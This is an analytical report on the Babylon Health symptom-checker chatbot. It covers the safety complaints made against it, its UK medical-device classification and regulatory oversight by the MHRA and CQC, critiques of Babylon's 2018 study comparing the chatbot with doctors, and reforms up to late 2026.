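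Babylon could have made a better argument. The GDPR protects data about a person's health more strictly than other personal data, but invented symptoms reveal nothing about the health of the person who types them. A company may use ordinary personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that the individual's rights do not outweigh. Babylon could have said that Watkins had made his tests public himself and that it needed to answer a serious accusation. However, he had published recordings of the chatbot's answers, not the hours he spent on the app, and Babylon could have defended those answers without disclosing his usage. A regulator might have decided either way.

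The OECD's *Babylon Health AI Chatbot Faces Criticism Over Unsafe Medical Advice*, an entry in its AI incident database, counts the publication as a violation of rights that had already happened, but that assessment is AI-generated and has no legal force. Neither a court nor the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces UK data protection law, is known to have ruled publicly on the matter.

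## Who could check the chatbot, and what the checks found

Babylon said its AI met regulatory standards, and no regulator publicly contradicted it. The standards of the time did not require anyone outside the company to test the chatbot before its release, so meeting them proved little about its advice. Babylon had registered the chatbot as a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk class. The maker of a Class I device must hold evidence that it is safe, but itself declares that evidence sufficient and then registers the device with the MHRA. *Babylon continues buying spree with another California-based practice* (MedCity News, 2021) explained that there was no approval process.

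Critics pointed out that spectacles and sticking plasters were in the same class as the chatbot, according to Medical Brief. So was the triage software behind the NHS 111 telephone line, as NHS England's *NHS Pathways is a Class 1 medical device* confirms, so Babylon's classification was not unusual. However, trained advisers operate the NHS software during a call, whereas Babylon's users had no adviser to help them.

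### How a product's stated purpose affected its class

In *Appendix 1* of its software guidance, the MHRA put symptom checkers in Class I unless they "allow direct diagnosis". Those that did belonged in Class IIa, which requires an outside body to assess the device before it goes on sale. A program allowed direct diagnosis if it made the diagnosis by itself, if it supplied the decisive information for one, or if its maker claimed it could perform diagnostic tasks as a clinician would. For products aimed at the public, even an "indicative diagnosis" might be enough. Software that only told people where to seek care was unlikely to count as a medical device.

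These rules were poorly suited to Watkins's complaints. His most serious recordings concerned triage. In one, the chatbot told a man with a possible heart attack to see a GP within six hours. Medical device law might not have covered a program that gave only that advice, even though following the advice could have been fatal.

Babylon described its product both as diagnostic and as not providing a diagnosis. Razzaki and colleagues called it the "Triage and Diagnostic System", then added in a footnote that they were not suggesting it provided a diagnosis. eMed's *Babylon Triage Product Information* (2022) states that the system is "not intended to be a replacement for a medical diagnosis". Under the wording of *Appendix 1*, Babylon's publicity comparing the chatbot with doctors was a reason to put it in Class IIa. But Powell dates that wording to 2020, so it may not have applied to Babylon's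 boldest claims, made in 2018. Powell argues that Babylon's vagueness about its products helped it avoid stricter rules. The vagueness is well documented, but it is harder to show that Babylon was vague in order to avoid those rules.

In 2018 the New Statesman reported that stricter European rules for medical software were due by May 2020. The EU then postponed them, and Britain left the EU's regulatory system before they took effect. Powell writes that the MHRA announced in 2020 that it would reclassify Babylon's devices. If so, the plan did not last, because by December the agency was telling Watkins that the expected change would not come into force.

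### Two regulators

The CQC's remit included remote triage and medical advice, so it could inspect Babylon's doctors and its GP practice. It used to refer anyone with concerns about an app to the MHRA. In September 2018, after taking legal advice, it decided that triage apps fell within its remit when they were part of a patient's route to care, according to Digital Health's *CQC to begin inspecting how triage apps affect care* (2019). Its inspectors would ask whether the provider had trained its staff and monitored the app, and whether the supplier had given assurances that the app was "safe and effective". The MHRA remained responsible for the safety of the software itself.

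The regulators' checks worked poorly when one company both made the software and provided the care, as Babylon did. The CQC asked the provider for the supplier's assurances, and the MHRA accepted the maker's declaration, so in both cases the information came from Babylon itself. Either regulator could have asked difficult questions, but neither had to test the chatbot on a set of cases.

After a pilot project on digital triage, the CQC wrote that there was "limited assurance or regulation" of how suppliers developed the clinical pathways in these tools. According to Pulse, the CQC also found that the tools' clinical performance varied greatly and that product regulators were not fully testing them. The CQC recommended that NHS bodies develop a "fair test of clinical performance" and publish the results. Rupert Spiegelberg, chief executive of the video consultation company DoctorLink, wanted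 an independent audit of every medical app. Pulse also noted that the official review of GP at Hand had not been asked to assess safety, so it could not support Babylon's claim that the NHS had validated its technology.

### The MHRA's letter and the secrecy rules

Watkins met the MHRA in October 2020 and raised the chatbot's safety, Babylon's promotional claims and a data breach earlier that year, in which an app user had gained access to other patients' video consultations. Duncan McPherson, the MHRA's clinical director for devices, and Johan Ordish, its head of software-related device technologies, replied on 4 December, "Your concerns are all valid and ones that we share" (HSJ, 2021).

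They also admitted that several of the issues Watkins had raised "fall outside of our existing remit", according to Lintern. They added that some of these might be important as the agency developed new rules for medical devices. They said confidentiality prevented them from saying more about any specific investigation, but they would act "if there is action to be taken".

The letter makes it very hard to dismiss Watkins as a troll. But McPherson and Ordish gave no error rate and did not say which of his recordings they accepted. "All valid" also covered the advertising and the data breach, so it cannot be read as a verdict on each triage complaint. Sharing his concerns also did not amount to finding that Babylon had broken the law.

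Babylon pointed out that it had received no penalty and said that the MHRA had made no public statement about its product's safety or compliance. It told MedCity News that it had never received notice of any regulatory action. These statements are compatible with the letter, which was private. The absence of a penalty is also weak evidence of safety when the maker certifies its own product and the regulator says part of the problem is outside its powers. Babylon said it was applying for certification under the European rules even though Brexit had made this unnecessary.

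On 10 March 2021, a few days after the letter became public, someone asked under the Freedom of Information Act for doctors' correspondence with the MHRA about Babylon since March 2019, and for the agency's responses. The agency refused in May, in *Freedom of Information request about Babylon Health correspondence (FOI 21/248)* (2021), citing section 44 of the Act, which exempts information that another law forbids an authority to release. That law was section 237 of the Enterprise Act 2002, which protects information about a business that a public authority obtains through its work, for as long as the business exists. The section 44 exemption is absolute, so the MHRA did not have to weigh secrecy against the public interest in knowing whether a health product was safe.

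The Enterprise Act made it unlikely that the MHRA's findings would be published, so the public could not tell whether the regulator had found nothing wrong, had found faults and quietly got Babylon to fix them, or had found faults it had no power to act on. Babylon could still cite the lack of public findings in its own defence. The Act allows disclosure if the business consents, so Babylon could have helped to settle the matter by agreeing to it.

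### Babylon's comparison with doctors

Because regulators provided so little, the main published evidence came from Babylon itself. On 27 June 2018, Parsa announced at the Royal College of Physicians in London that the company's AI had scored 81% on questions from the GP qualifying exam, against an average pass mark of 72%. Razzaki and colleagues published the details, along with a larger test in which the program and seven GPs assessed the same kind of invented patients.

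Independent doctors wrote 100 vignettes for the larger test. Other GPs, some of them Babylon employees, played the patients. The program assessed each patient, as did some of the seven doctors, who took a history, listed possible conditions and recommended where the patient should go. An emergency doctor from Harvard then set the least and most urgent acceptable advice for each case.

| Measure | Babylon | Doctors' average |
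|---|---|---|
| Cases where the list included the right condition | 80.0% | 83.9% |
| Share of listed conditions that were right | 44.4% | 43.6% |
| Triage at least as urgent as the judge's minimum ("safe") | 97.0% | 93.1% |
| Triage within the judge's acceptable range ("appropriate") | 90.0% | 90.5% |

The last two rows, which matter most for the dispute with Watkins, imply that the program under-triaged 3% of cases and was too cautious in 7%, while the doctors under-triaged 6.9% and were too cautious in 2.6%. On this evidence the program was more cautious than the doctors, the opposite of what Watkins's recordings suggest.

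But the figures depended heavily on the judge. When three of Babylon's own GPs repeated the exercise, they put the program's under-triage rate at 10%, 19% and 10%. They also judged the human doctors more harshly, so the program stayed slightly ahead on safety. Still, under-triage rates for the same 100 recommendations ranged from 3% to 19%, so Babylon's count of 20 "genuine errors" in Watkins's tests could also have varied widely depending on who sat on its panel.

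The exam result was weaker evidence. The program correctly answered 13 of 15 questions from one part of the exam and 27 of 36 from another, and the average of those two percentages is 81%. Razzaki and colleagues counted an answer as right if the correct condition was among the program's top three. They used only questions about taking a history and making a diagnosis, and acknowledged that the result did not show the program could pass the whole exam.

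### The objections of Coiera, Fraser and Wong

Enrico Coiera, a professor of medical informatics in Australia, published a detailed critique in *Paper Review* two days after the announcement (Coiera, 2018). He objected first to the choice of cases. Every vignette described a condition that the program already covered, which ruled out skin problems, pregnancy and children. The doctors could not leave out the subjects they were weak in. Coiera compared this to testing a program on the data used to build it. That comparison goes too far, because Razzaki and colleagues had kept the test vignettes separate from those used in development. But a real patient may have a condition the program doesn't cover, and the test could not show what would happen then.

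Coiera also objected that Babylon had done no statistical tests. One of the seven doctors, Doctor B, did far worse than the others at diagnosis, and Coiera calculated that without Doctor B the humans beat the program on every diagnostic measure. His calculation is correct, though the margin on one measure is only 0.3 percentage points. The program still leads on safe triage, at 97.0% against about 93.7%. Saurabh Johri replied for Babylon that Doctor B was a registered doctor who saw real patients, which is a fair reason to keep the result in.

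The small sample is a more serious problem for the triage result. With three unsafe recommendations in 100, the true safety score could plausibly be anywhere from about 91% to 99%, a range that includes the doctors' 93.1%. Baker and colleagues published the same data in a journal in 2020, with confidence intervals for the doctors' averages. Their new abstract described the program's safety as "comparable" to that of doctors, whereas the 2018 abstract had called its triage advice "safer".

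Coiera then wrote a letter to *The Lancet* with Hamish Fraser and David Wong, two specialists in health informatics. In *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers* (2018), they noted that doctors had entered the symptoms. Unlike doctors, ordinary users often don't know which details matter. Babylon itself had said that outcomes could vary with the symptom selected, so a test in which doctors chose the symptoms left out a likely source of error. According to Digital Health's *Review says Babylon’s AI claims lack ‘convincing evidence’* (2018), the three concluded that the study offered no "convincing evidence" that the program could outperform doctors "in any realistic situation", and that the program might do significantly worse.

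Postelnicu reported in *Researchers question Babylon claims that its system beat doctors at RCGP exam* that they also commended Babylon for publishing its methods, and blamed the lack of oversight for giving companies little incentive to seek independent evaluation. Johri said that Babylon had never meant to claim superiority "in natural settings" and was already running a larger, real-world study. His account is closer to the paper's caveats than to Parsa's presentation. More than a year later, Megan Mahoney of Stanford, who co-wrote the paper, told Undark that it was "great for an internal validation study" but that she would not put the program into practice on that basis alone.

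The study does not refute Watkins, though none of this shows that the chatbot was more dangerous than a doctor. The study tested a version that Babylon had not yet released, and the published scores do not separate emergencies from minor complaints, so a 97% overall score could hide repeated failures with heart attacks. When Razzaki and colleagues recalculated the diagnostic results to give common diseases more weight, the program included the right condition 97.9% of the time, against 85.3% for the doctors. The researchers warned that a few vignettes could swing these figures. Their method also gives the least weight to rare emergencies, where a missed diagnosis can do the most damage.

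### What former staff said

Hugh Harvey worked at Babylon for about a year and left in late 2017. Sifted's *The rise — and fall — of Babylon* (2023) gives his role as head of regulatory affairs for clinical AI. He said that junior doctors had written the clinical pathways in the original spreadsheet. He told MedCity News that staff had slept in the office to finish a "big, flashy-looking thing" for a BBC film crew, and that it was "nothing like the actual real product".

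Harvey is a valuable witness to the system that Watkins tested in 2017. But he left before the June 2018 comparison, so his claim that Babylon "cherry-picked" the exam questions is not first-hand, and he could not have seen how the company handled most of Watkins's complaints. Other insiders support his general picture of overselling. Two former senior employees told Sifted that a marketing firm had mocked up a video Parsa showed at the June 2018 event, in which a patient got a diagnosis through a new portal. Parsa had told the audience that "none of this is a show". Their account is evidence about Babylon's marketing, but it is little help in judging how often the chatbot missed a heart attack.

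Watkins also received anonymous emails from people who said they had worked at Babylon, some of which MedCity News reviewed. One wrote that the chatbot was "not AI at all", and that its probability model was "definitely NOT built on ANY good quality data" but on local doctors' subjective opinions. Babylon did rely on experts for its symptom probabilities, which is normal when data are scarce, though such estimates may be good or bad. But it used epidemiological data for disease frequencies, which contradicts the word "any". Nobody has corroborated the claim that the experts' estimates were too inconsistent to use. Babylon could have answered that claim by publishing the model's figures, as Coiera had suggested.

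Watkins said that employees would have spoken openly in 2018 if non-disclosure agreements had not kept them quiet. Such agreements are common in technology companies, and under British law they cannot stop a worker from making a protected disclosure to a regulator. An employee who feared being sued might still have said nothing, but no named member of staff has publicly described being silenced by an agreement.

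### The rules in late 2026

Makers of low-risk devices in Britain still declare their own compliance, according to the government's *Information on how AI is used in Health* (December 2025). The rules have changed more for products already on sale. Since June 2025, makers have had to run a planned safety-monitoring system, investigate serious incidents and report them to the MHRA, and look for rising trends in less serious ones. A company in Babylon's position could no longer just wait for patients to report harm, though it would still collect the evidence itself.

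Further reform is likely. A National Commission on regulating AI in healthcare received 761 responses to its call for evidence, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the existing framework was sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* reports that in September 2026 the Commission recommended continuous monitoring in real use, tougher powers and public access to safety information. Public access would address the secrecy that frustrated Watkins. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026), but this does not in itself change the law.

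Many people now take their symptoms to general chatbots instead. In a survey cited by the government, just under one in ten people named these as their most frequent source of health information. Their stated purpose again partly determines whether medical device law covers them. A lawyer quoted in Lewis Silkin's *Ali Vaziri comments for Vogue Business on AI health chatbots* (2026) thought that OpenAI's ChatGPT Health might face device obligations despite its careful disclaimers. In *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian, or therapist* (2025), Ruani objected that companies had released general chatbots without mandatory safety trials or agreed tests for preventing harm. University and hospital researchers do much of the independent testing voluntarily. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (2026), ChatGPT 4o agreed with physicians on the urgency of 76.1%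 of cases, compared with 53.1% for nurses and 47.0% for xAI's Grok 3. Newer models have since replaced both chatbots, and the study did not test what happens when a worried parent types in the symptoms.
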